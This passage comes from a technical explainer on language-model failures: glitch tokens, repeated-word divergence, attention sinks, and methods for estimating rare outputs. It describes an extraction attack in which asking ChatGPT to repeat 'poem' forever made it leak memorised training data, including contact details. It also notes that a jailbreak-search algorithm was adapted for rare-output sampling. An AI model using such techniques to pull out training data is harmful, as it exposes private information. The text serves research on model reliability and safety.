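If filters remove a string from the training data completely, a failure on it isn't strictly an in-distribution failure. But the right answer is clear when a user asks the model to repeat the string, which was not true of the bracket strings on which two rules disagreed.

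Deployed models receive unfiltered text, and under-trained tokens turn up in user names, program code and languages with little training text. Gemma's vocabulary contains German words in an archaic spelling, and Qwen1.5's contains Korean characters that are valid but never occur in normal writing. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that a programmer could easily run into. A model correctly described an icon library when the prompt contained "fort awesome", but it described a game about building forts when the prompt contained "fortawesome", which is a single token.

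### False alarms

Computers store most characters outside the basic Latin alphabet as two to four bytes, and BPE can merge bytes across the boundaries between characters. Some tokens therefore contain only part of a character. The indicators flag many of these tokens, often correctly, but Land and Bartolo couldn't confirm them because a prompt can't contain part of a character on its own.

They also set aside unreachable tokens, which the tokenizer never produces from text. For example, the indicator correctly identifies over 1,400 emoji tokens in Cohere's Command R models as untrained, but users can't trigger them by typing an emoji, so they don't pose the risk that the indicator suggests.

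Testing with prompts also misclassifies some tokens. Jamba, a model from AI21, has a start-of-text token that is common in training but appears only as input, so the model gives it a probability of about 1 in 100 million and fails the test despite having no fault. Other tokens pass the strict 1% test but still cause errors in other prompts.

Vector length is only informative if the developers used suitable training settings. The first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay, so its unused input vectors didn't shrink. Land and Bartolo say that finding its undertrained tokens requires the indicators based on output vectors. Developers often don't document these settings.

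### Well-trained tokens that fail together

An indicator that scores tokens one at a time can't detect a failure that depends on a combination of tokens. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) built such combinations from tokens that contain part of a character. In one pair, the first token contains two of the three bytes of a letter used in Hindi, and the second contains the missing byte followed by a Chinese character. Together they form valid text that hardly anyone would write.

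To rule out under-training as the cause, Jang and colleagues ranked the tokens in each vocabulary with Land and Bartolo's indicators and used only those from the better-trained half. They then asked five models to reproduce the pairs, and counted a failure only if a model got a pair wrong on all four prompts. For comparison, they tested pairs of whole-character tokens with similar indicator scores. They also retested the original text after splitting it at character boundaries.

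| Model | Failures on partial-character pairs | Same text, split between characters | Whole-character pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 5% | 0% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 50% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 12% | 0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 55% | 8% |

In four of the five models, splitting the text into different tokens prevented many of the failures, so the strangeness of the text can't be the only cause. Jang and colleagues couldn't explain why Command R was the exception. Command R also has almost 1.5 million possible pairs of this kind, far too many to check as easily as single tokens.

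Other failures, such as those that occur when a prompt repeats one word many times, involve only ordinary tokens. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 gave very strange replies to the words "see the below" followed by a dash. The post's author thinks the model treated the message as unfinished text and continued it. Inspecting the embeddings of such common tokens would not reveal these failures.

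### Newer detectors

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a detector that looks for clusters of glitch tokens among the embeddings. Up to 99% of the tokens it flagged were real glitch tokens, but on average it found only 63% of those that existed.

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, search for tokens that make a model uncertain. They ask the model to repeat a token and compute the entropy of its next prediction,

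$$H = -\sum_k P(k) \ln P(k),$$

which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. From a starting token, the search looks at the 32 tokens with the nearest embeddings and uses a gradient to estimate the entropy for each. It runs the model on the eight highest, moves to the one with the highest measured entropy and repeats the process.

Three methods each picked 1,000 suspected glitch tokens in each of ten models. On average, 612 of the entropy search's suspects were glitch tokens, compared with 554 for the embedding indicator and 41 for the cluster method. The embedding indicator came close to the entropy search without running the model to choose its suspects. It found more glitch tokens than the entropy search on Llama 3.1 8B (664 against 568), but far fewer on Llama 2 7B (100 against 319).

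Wu and colleagues count a token as failing if the model's top prediction is wrong in all of their prompts. This is a looser test than requiring a probability below 1%, so their count may include tokens that a model has seen fairly often but copies unreliably. A short vector does not reliably identify such tokens. The entropy search can also miss failures, because a model that confidently replaces one string with another has low entropy.

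### Rare tokens with long vectors in gpt-oss

Open weights can also reveal weaknesses in closed models that use the same tokenizer. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation, the open model's vocabulary of 201,088 tokens extends the one used by GPT-4o and o4-mini. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) reports that GPT-5 uses the same base vocabulary.

Finke measured the length of every token's embedding in gpt-oss. About 936 tokens had very short embeddings, with lengths around 2. Nearly all of them were placeholders or bytes that never occur in valid text. Embedding length had correctly identified untrained tokens, but not ones that would cause problems for many users.

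The troublesome tokens had long vectors. Among non-English tokens, those with the longest vectors, around 200, were phrases from Chinese gambling and pornography sites and words in languages such as Abkhaz and Thai. When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word for "people". A search for short vectors would have ranked the Abkhaz word near the bottom.

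Finke asked GPT-5 and gpt-oss to translate Chinese tokens with the longest vectors and name the language. The models recognised some and not others, which suggests that the training data contained at least some of these phrases. This doesn't explain why their vectors are so long. A reader objected that many factors affect vector length and that the weight-decay explanation depends on training details that OpenAI may not have published. Whatever the reason, a token that a model has seen a few times may not resemble one that it has never seen.

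*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) examined the vocabularies of GPT models and 23 others. GPT's was the most polluted, with over 40% of its Chinese tokens longer than two characters relating to pornography or online gambling.

### Repairs

Land and Bartolo advise developers to build the tokenizer from text representative of the model's training data, and to process text identically at every stage. Developers can find unreachable tokens by converting every token to text and back, and can check for under-trained tokens after a small trial run, before the full training run.

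The Gemma team corrected its handling of HTML tag tokens after Land and Bartolo reported the problem. Changing the tokenizer removes old glitch tokens but can introduce new ones. Some suspect strings caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none seemed to do so in Claude 3, which apparently has a different tokenizer. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many tokens from their shared vocabulary, and GPT-4o's new vocabulary added the gambling phrases. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) says that under-trained tokens are still seldom identified.

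In the latest large survey, Tang and colleagues asked ten open models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. Each model failed at least one task on 12% to 20% of its tokens, and failed to repeat 7% to 10%. A single wrong answer counted as a failure, so these rates don't show that the problem has grown since 2024. By this standard, Llama 3.1 8B fails to repeat 9% of its tokens, while Land and Bartolo confirmed only 0.4% for Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size.

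Deleting the rule that creates a bad token makes the tokenizer leave that text in smaller pieces, but it can also break good tokens that are built from the bad one. For example, "Infrastructure" works properly but is built from "rastructure", so deleting the rule for the fragment breaks the whole word. When Tang and colleagues deleted all the rules that create bad tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, the share of failing tokens rose from 17.2% to 18.9%.

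Their own method doesn't change the rules. After the tokenizer has run, a lookup table replaces each known glitch token with a sequence of other tokens that spells the same text. A search chooses the sequence that the model handles best. This fixed 85% of the failing tokens on average, compared with 71% for the best of three methods that alter the model's internal workings. Some tokens can't be fixed this way, because no combination of normal tokens spells the same text.

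The search chooses replacements by testing the same three skills that the final score measures, although with different prompts, so the 85% may overstate the method's benefit. Tests on other tasks are a better measure. On questions about names, exact copying and code completion with glitch tokens in the input, average accuracy over five models rose from 45% to 68%. Developers also have to rebuild the table whenever they change the model, and building it took up to about two hours on eight data-centre graphics cards.

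There is little evidence on whether the newest closed models have this problem. Tang and colleagues write that it persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. However, for GPT-6 they cite a user's bug report about endless repetition. For Claude, they cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a post in which the strange replies followed ordinary words. Outsiders can't rank these models' tokens by their embeddings, so they have to guess which strings to try.

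## One word repeated many times in a large language model

A word that occurs millions of times in a model's training data can also cause failures if it is repeated enough times in a row. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever. It wrote the word several hundred times and then switched to unrelated text, a change they call divergence. Some of this text came word for word from the training data. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered over 10,000 memorised passages, some containing people's contact details.

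In July 2023, Nasr and colleagues found this failure by prompting, and several other people found it independently in early August. None of them realised at first that the model was reproducing training data. Nobody predicted the failure from a model's weights.

The number of tokens in the word strongly affected whether the model kept repeating it. In gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model, the probability of writing a one-token word again fell from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repeats. If we count another repeat as the right answer, the loss rose from 0.1 to more than 6.9. With words of two or three tokens, the probability stayed above 99% after several thousand repeats. Nasr and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

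Other models diverge too. Nasr, Rando and colleagues tested 12 open models in a later version of the work, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025). All 12 diverged, at widely varying rates, such as 32% for OPT 1.3B and 85% for Pythia 1.4B. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 runs. These models produced memorised text much less often. LLaMA 65B did so in less than 0.14% of cases.

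### How a model marks its first token

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced the failure to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. The sink is usually the first token in the text. On one common account, models need sinks because a head's attention weights must sum to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. The bracket-counting Python model had a sink built into its softmax, but most language models don't, so they learn to use the first token instead.

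Models depend heavily on these sinks. Developers can save memory by letting a model attend only to the latest tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) then rises by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens are excluded. Keeping just four of those tokens returns perplexity to its previous level.

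Yona and colleagues found that models create the sink in two stages. The first attention layer marks the first token. One or two neurons in an early MLP layer then detect the mark and add very large values to that token's hidden state, the vector that passes from layer to layer. Heads in later layers attend strongly to the enlarged vector.

LLaMA-2 marks the first token indirectly, because position affects only how strongly tokens attend to each other and no signal labels a token as the first. Yona and colleagues found that the first layer's heads tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. A token can't attend to later tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. The layer therefore detects a token that has nothing else to attend to, and a single neuron in the next MLP layer perfectly separated first tokens from the rest.

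### Why a repeated word looks like a first token

A head's output is an average, weighted by attention, of one vector from each token it attends to, called the token's value. For the first token, the output is its own value. If a text consists of many copies of one token, every value is the same vector $v$, so the average is $v$ at every position. Information about position can change the attention weights but not this average.

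A real prompt has other tokens before the run, and they pull the average away from $v$, but less so as the run grows. For example, suppose values are single numbers, three earlier tokens have values of 0, 1 and 2, and the repeated word has a value of 5. If a head attends equally to every token, its output after $n$ copies is $(3 + 5n)/(3 + n)$.

| Copies of the word | Head's output | Distance from the output for a first token (5) |
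|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 97 | 4.88 | 0.12 |
| 997 | 4.988 | 0.012 |

If a neuron in the next layer switches on when this output exceeds 4.9, it will stay off for the first 117 copies and switch on at the 118th. It would also switch on if the word were the first token in the text, which is the case it functions to detect.

The same arithmetic may explain why longer words are safe. If a word consists of two tokens with values of 5 and 1, repeating it many times gives an average of about 3, which matches neither token's value.

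Yona and colleagues proved that the convergence holds in general. If $k$ tokens come before the run, $r$ is the length of the longest value vector, and $\delta$ limits how much attention scores can differ, the attention output for the last copy differs from the output for a lone token by at most

$$\frac{2rk\,e^{\delta}}{n}.$$

In the example, $\delta$ is 0 because attention is equal, so the limit after 997 copies is 30/997, or about 0.03, compared with a true distance of 0.012. They then extended the result through all the layers of a transformer. This work builds on an earlier proof by Barbero and colleagues that the internal representations of long repeated inputs collapse towards each other.

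The theorem doesn't give the number of copies a real model needs. If $\delta$ is 5, the limit is 148 times as large, so guaranteeing the same closeness takes 148 times as many copies. Yona and colleagues compared the first attention layer's output for a single token with its output during a run of 500 copies of that token after a short prefix. In LLaMA-2, the two outputs clearly converged for all four words they tried.

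### From the mark to unrelated text

When the first layer processes copies of the repeated word as if they were first tokens, the neurons that create the attention sink amplify those copies too. Yona and colleagues found this in four models.

| Model | Copies needed to create a sink | Neurons responsible |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 450 | 1 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 1,000 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 2 |
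| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 | 2 |

In the middle layers of LLaMA-2, the repeated tokens drew about as much attention as the first token of an ordinary sentence. To check the cause, Yona and colleagues set the outputs of the responsible neurons to zero. This sharply shrank the hidden states of both the first token and the repeated tokens in all four models, so the same neurons amplify both.

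The last step, from abnormal attention to unrelated text, is the least certain. Nasr and colleagues suggested in 2023 that repeating a word has a similar effect to the token that separates documents in the training data. A model learns to ignore everything before that token, so it might respond to a long run of one word by starting a new document. They also noticed that, in LLaMA 7B, the last layer's attention queries for repeated tokens came to resemble the query for the start-of-text token.

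Later work on these very large values, known as massive activations, fits this idea. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they appear abruptly within one layer, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that they make a token's hidden state nearly constant from layer to layer. A copy of "poem" with such a hidden state might carry little information about the word or the instruction to repeat it. But Sun and colleagues also found that massive activations and attention sinks don't have to occur together if the model normalises its vectors at a different point. Yona and colleagues say they don't know how the sinks lead to memorised text.

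In LLaMA-2, long runs of "Another", "bit" and "dust" did not create sinks, although the theorem applies to every token. Perhaps the runs were still too short, or the layer might not mark these words strongly even when they come first.

### An independent test of the averaging

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested the averaging account in five open models in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*. They forced the 16th token of ordinary text to attend only to itself, as the first token must, and counted the attention heads that then gave this token more than 30% of their attention on average.

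| Model | Heads before the change | Heads after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.7% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1% | 74% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 51% |
| Pythia 1B | 0% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4% | 15% |

Changing the position information in the first token's key, by contrast, did not substantially weaken its sink in any of the models.

They then used sequences of 64 identical tokens without changing the attention. In Llama 3.2 3B, massive activations appeared at every position. When they put one different token near the start, the activations appeared before it but faded after it, because the later tokens were now averaging different values. The pattern was clear in three models but weaker in Mistral and Pythia, where it also depended on the choice of tokens.

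Marking a token in LLaMA-2 may require the first three layers rather than the first alone, which complicates the account of that model. Kiya and colleagues found that forcing a token to attend to itself in the first three layers produced at least 90% of the full effect in every model, but forcing this in only the first layer had little effect in LLaMA-2 or Qwen2. They measured attention and activations but not whether the models diverged, so their results support the early part of the explanation but not the last step.

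### The correction and its cost

Yona and colleagues used the mechanism to design a small correction. While the model processes a prompt, the correction records one sink neuron's activation at the second token, where no sink should form, and gives the neuron that activation at every later token. The first token keeps its usual activation, so the model keeps the sink it needs.

They report that the correction prevents the divergence, and give examples in which LLaMA-1 diverged before the correction but not after. They don't report how often each model diverged with and without it, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

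The correction changed scores only slightly on the five standard benchmarks that Yona and colleagues used. LLaMA-2's scores changed by between −0.2 and +1.0 percentage points, and LLaMA-1's by between −1.8 and +0.3. Mistral's fell on all five, by 0.5 to 1.1 points, which suggests that the correction does slightly harm Mistral, though Yona and colleagues call all these changes negligible. They did not report the correction's effect on the loss on ordinary text, which would be a more sensitive test.

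### A wider class than exact repeats

The mechanism also implies that a wider class of inputs, which need not contain exact repeats, will cause failures. Yona and colleagues confirmed that such inputs create the same abnormal sinks in LLaMA-2. A filter that blocks long runs of one word would stop the failure that users had reported but miss the other inputs. Correcting the neuron can address both kinds of failure, since both depend on it.

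The evidence for the wider class is narrower than the evidence for repeated words. It consists mainly of the size of the hidden states in a few examples, and Yona and colleagues did not measure how often inputs in the wider class lead the model to produce memorised text. They also found that the way the first layer detects a first token was specific to LLaMA-2, so the inputs that belong to the class probably differ between models.

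Users and researchers had known about the divergence for well over a year before Yona and colleagues published the mechanism in March 2025. The mechanism let them replace the description "one word, many times" with a rule about what the first layers compute, and that rule also covers inputs that people would not otherwise have grouped with repeated words. Reading the network therefore showed that a known failure occurs on more kinds of input, whereas in the toy models that failed on doubled letters it revealed a failure that nobody had reported.

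### Other errors with repeated words

Some errors on repeated words don't come from attention sinks. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked small models to count ten copies of "apple". Llama 3.2 1B answered 8 and the 3B version answered 14. Ten copies are far fewer than the hundreds or thousands that create sinks, and the attention patterns showed no sign of collapse. A simple probe recovered the number of copies from the models' internal activity almost perfectly. Venkatesh traced the error to MLP layers near the end of the network, which replaced the correct count with a fixed wrong answer.

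In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) placed up to 30 copies of a noun before a new sentence and measured the probability that the model would complete the sentence with that noun. In 12 of 13 open models, the average probability peaked before 30 copies and then fell. For Qwen2.5-14B, it dropped from 22% after three copies to 6.5% after 30. Wang reports a drop in all 13 models, but on a measure that can't be negative. Wang doesn't claim that sinks are the cause.

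### Newer models

Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that the original attack on ChatGPT had been fixed, but that the general problem of divergence remained. They tested models that are now well behind the best ones.

Some developers have since changed the attention mechanism. Kiya and colleagues cite Qwen3-Next and OpenAI's gpt-oss as signs that reducing sinks and massive activations is becoming more important. One approach adds a gate that lets a head output nothing, which removes the need for a sink. Another builds a sink into the softmax, as in the bracket-counting model, which also changes the averaging. If the built-in sink and each copy of a word have equal attention scores, one copy gets half of the attention, while nine copies together get 90%. The head then outputs $0.5v$ for one copy and $0.9v$ for nine, so the next layer could tell them apart.

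Experiments are needed to show whether trained models use that difference. No one seems to have published measurements of how often the leading models of late 2026 diverge when asked to repeat a word.

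## Estimating rare outputs without an example of one

Users had already reported the repeated-word failure when researchers traced its cause. Other failures may be so rare that nobody has seen one, but researchers can still try to calculate how often they would occur. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this low probability estimation. Given a model $M$, a distribution $D$ of inputs and a target token $t$, the task is to estimate

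$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[M(x) = t],$$

where $M(x)$ is the token with the highest logit. An ordinary random test would almost always give an estimate of zero, whether the probability was $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$. The difference can matter, because a deployed model may process far more inputs than it saw in training, and an attacker can deliberately choose inputs that were rare.

Wu and Hilton tested estimation methods on small transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight input distributions. These included random English words, strings of hexadecimal characters, and sequences of Python tokens that always end with a colon. Each distribution picks every token independently. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. For each combination of model and distribution, they then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between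 $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and gave each estimation method about 65,536 runs. If a token has a probability of $10^{-7}$, that many random inputs would fail to produce it more than 99% of the time.

The "true" values are also uncertain for the rarest targets. A token with probability $10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured frequency is typically off by about half.

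### Steering towards the rare output

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution $q$, which makes the rare output more common, and corrects for this by weighting each input. If $p$ is the original distribution, then

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x)=t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the model outputs $t$ and 0 otherwise.

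Suppose a model outputs $t$ only when two particular positions both contain the word "harbour", and the word appears in each position independently in one of every 1,000 inputs. The true probability of $t$ is then one in a million. If $q$ instead puts "harbour" in each position half the time, a quarter of the sampled inputs trigger the output. Each of those inputs gets a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 4 in a million, so the average over all samples is one in a million. A hundred runs would typically estimate this probability to within 17%, while random sampling would need about 33 million runs for the same accuracy.

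The difficulty is finding a good $q$. Wu and Hilton's token-gradient method (Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling) adjusts each position separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much each token would raise the target's logit, then sets

$$q_i(x_i) \propto p_i(x_i)\, e^{s_i(x_i)/T},$$

where $s_i(x_i)$ is the average estimated effect of putting token $x_i$ in position $i$, and $T$ controls how strongly the method favours helpful tokens. These effects depend on the other tokens in the input, so the method draws a batch of 256 inputs, updates the scores and repeats.

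This method can't represent combinations of tokens. If a model outputs the target only when the last two tokens match, no token in either position makes the target more likely by itself. The doubled-letter failure has this form.

The random-walk method (Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling) can handle combinations because it scores whole inputs by the target's actual logit. It repeatedly proposes changing one token, using a gradient to favour promising replacements. It then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to $p(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}$, where $M_t(x)$ is the target's logit. Wu and Hilton adapted the way it proposes changes from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

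### Extrapolating from internal values

Both of these methods fail if the search never reaches a triggering input. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to a model's internal values on ordinary inputs and calculates how often the model would output the target under that distribution.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition, a recombination method, records the model's final vector, just before the unembedding, on 65,536 random inputs. It splits each vector into the part along one chosen direction and everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent, to make about 4.3 billion artificial vectors. The estimate is the share of these vectors that give the target the highest logit.

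For example, suppose the network produces the target output only when both parts are unusually large, and each is unusually large once in 1,000 runs. In 10,000 runs, each part would be large about ten times, but probably never both in the same run. Pairing every value of one part with every value of the other gives 100 million combinations, of which about 10 × 10 = 100 would produce the target output. The estimated probability is therefore about one in a million, and no input in the sample has to trigger the output for this to work.

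The method first rescales the vectors so that different directions are uncorrelated, then chooses the direction of the shortest vector that would make the target win. For any given second part, the first parts that make the target win form one unbroken range, so the program can sort the values and count the successes without checking every pair.

The method's weak point is its assumption that the parts are independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that rescaling makes them uncorrelated, but not necessarily independent. If the second part is large only when the first is near zero, the two may be uncorrelated yet never large together, and recombining them as if they were independent would predict an output that never occurs. When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more samples, its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of importance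 sampling, so the independence assumption was limiting it.

A simple baseline is to fit a normal distribution to the target's logit minus the highest logit. If this difference averages −10 with a standard deviation of 2, the target has the highest logit only when the difference is five standard deviations above its average, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million.

### Accuracy and triggering inputs

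Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ with the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1.$$

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio between the estimated and true probabilities, so the same proportional error counts equally for very rare and more common outputs. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The larger penalty for low estimates suits a safety test, where underestimating a danger is worse than overestimating it.

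The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The best constant is a single probability used as the estimate for every target in a distribution. Its loss is about the lowest that random sampling can achieve here.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal distribution | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombination | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
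| Token gradients | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size. Of its two versions, the token-gradient method was ahead on the one-layer model and the random walk clearly ahead on the four-layer one. Wu and Hilton think that larger models depend more on interactions between tokens, which the token-gradient method ignores. Results varied a lot between input distributions. On the four-layer model, the random walk scored 0.55 on one kind of prompt and a worse 2.08 on hexadecimal strings, where no method did well.

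These estimates are still rough, since a loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate nearly four times too low or eleven times too high. Wu and Hilton also applied a correction that improved the scores, partly because many raw estimates were zero. They fitted it to the true probabilities of the other targets, which someone investigating an unseen failure wouldn't have. But the comparison understates one advantage of recombination. It can use the same 65,536 runs for all 256 targets, while importance sampling needs new runs for each one.

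Only importance sampling produces inputs that trigger the output. Researchers could look for what those inputs have in common, as García-Carrasco and colleagues did with acronyms that a model got wrong. Recombination estimates the output's probability but produces no inputs, and its artificial vectors may not match any real input. It can indicate that a failure exists, but it doesn't help describe the kind of input that causes it.

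An estimate can sometimes warn of a failure even when nobody can find an input that causes it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that applies SHA-256, a hash function that nobody knows how to reverse, to its input. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of its probability, $2^{-256}$. An estimate can also help developers fix a model if they can train the model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, in which developers find bad inputs and train on them. With extrapolation, it could in principle reduce failures for which nobody can find an input.

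The experiments covered only single-token outputs and independently chosen input tokens. A later paper, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), considers longer outputs, where the randomness comes from sampling the model's output tokens. Its method periodically shifts the runs towards partial answers that seem, based on the model's internal activity, more likely to end in the rare event. The paper reports more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on safety-related tasks, in both small and large models.

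The ideal guide for such a search would give the probability that each partial answer ends in the event. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) observes that, before the first word, this probability is the quantity the researchers want to estimate. A guide is also hard to train, because ordinary runs contain so few examples of the event.

### Estimates without running the network

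For a much simpler kind of network, ARC has since developed estimates that require no runs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied MLPs that alternate matrix multiplications with ReLU functions. The weights are random, as they are before training, and the inputs are independent, normally distributed numbers. The method uses a particular network's weights to approximate the distribution of values in each layer from the distribution in the layer before.

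The method summarises each distribution by its cumulants, up to some chosen order. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one.

A matrix multiplication is the easy step, because the cumulants of weighted sums follow directly from those of the inputs. For the ReLU function, the method uses a Hermite expansion, which rewrites a function as a sum of polynomials suited to normally distributed inputs. If two neurons receive normal inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance $\rho$, the covariance of their outputs is

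$$\sum_{k \ge 1} \frac{c_k^2}{k!}\,\rho^k,$$

where $c_k$ measures how much of the $k$-th polynomial the ReLU function contains.

For example, suppose one neuron receives $x_1$ and another receives $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$. Their inputs have a covariance of 0.6. For ReLU, $c_1$ is 0.5 and $c_2$ is about 0.4, so the first two terms are 0.150 and 0.029. Their sum, 0.179, is close to the exact covariance of the outputs, 0.180.

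In a wide random network with $n$ neurons per layer, different neurons in the same layer usually have a covariance of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 256 neurons this is about 0.06, so the later terms quickly become negligible. But a neuron's covariance with itself doesn't shrink with width. In the example it is 1, and the first two terms give 0.330 instead of the exact 0.341. Wu and colleagues therefore separately handle cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

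To reach a typical error of $\varepsilon$ on a network of width $n$, random sampling takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of about $n^2$ operations each. The best version of the cumulant method takes about $n/\varepsilon^2$ operations in total, so its advantage grows with the width. Wu and colleagues proved this for sufficiently small errors and networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU.

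In experiments with ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling on networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient on networks with four. On networks with eight hidden layers, the highest-order version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not elapsed time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

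The advantage was greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability. They gave the cumulant method about as much computation as $N = 5{,}695$ random runs. It sometimes achieved a relative error below 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than $1/N$, or about 1 in 570,000. At that probability, the typical error from $N$ random runs is ten times the probability, so guessing zero would be better. The cumulant method outperformed every alternative tested until probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than $1/N$.

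The method doesn't yet apply to trained networks. In a random network, the low-order cumulants capture most of what matters, but training can create relationships among many values at once. For example, ten values that are each 1 or −1 can have a product that is always 1 even though any nine of them are independent. Only a statistic that involves all ten can detect this relationship. AIcrowd, which organises the estimation contest with ARC, writes that the new methods break down as depth grows and calls estimates for trained networks "remarkably hard".

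Even for random networks, the method estimates how often an output occurs but doesn't show which inputs cause it. It also offers no guarantee for a particular network, unlike the proofs about transformers that find the maximum.

### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to extend such estimates to every network. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that some mechanistic procedure, given suitable advice, does at least as well as random sampling for any amount of computation. The advice is an explanation of the network's structure and can be about as long as the list of weights.

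*Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out the principle in more detail. The estimator may take about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, and its squared error must be at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output, as it is with sampling. The advice given to the estimator could contain the answer itself. To prevent this, ARC gives the network an extra input $c$ and requires accuracy on average over random values of $c$, so the advice would have to contain far too many answers.

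ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it strictly applies its rule against extrapolating from sample runs. Suppose a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for a network's average output over $2^{30}$ possible inputs, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs checked. Random sampling would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would change the estimate only for those 100 inputs, giving an average of $100/2^{30}$, unless the advice gave a reason to expect the same output on other inputs.

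The argument for the principle is that a large departure from what one would expect must have a cause. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits as input and should output 1 half the time, but does so 49% of the time. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the cause is a connection between parts of the circuit, the advice can identify that connection. If the circuit uses only its first ten bits and happens to output 1 in 49% of the 1,024 cases, the advice can list those bits, and the estimator can check every case.

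Understanding structure can bring much larger gains for rare failures. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is $10^{-18}$. Researchers could estimate this probability by studying each condition separately, without seeing all three together.

One reader objected that ARC was comparing its methods with the simplest kind of sampling, and that the benefit comes from exploiting structure, whether or not one also samples. A member of ARC replied that a mechanistic estimator should be able to exploit the same structure as any clever sampling method. In principle, one can treat the sampling program as the network and its random numbers as the inputs, then apply the conjecture to that program. The member conceded that this argument isn't quite conclusive.

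A more serious problem is that it may be infeasible to find the structure in a network's finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that reading its code teaches you nothing useful that you couldn't learn by running it. If a network's weights could be scrambled this way, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center therefore wants to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. *Competing with sampling* conjectures that building an explanation this way needn't take much longer than training.

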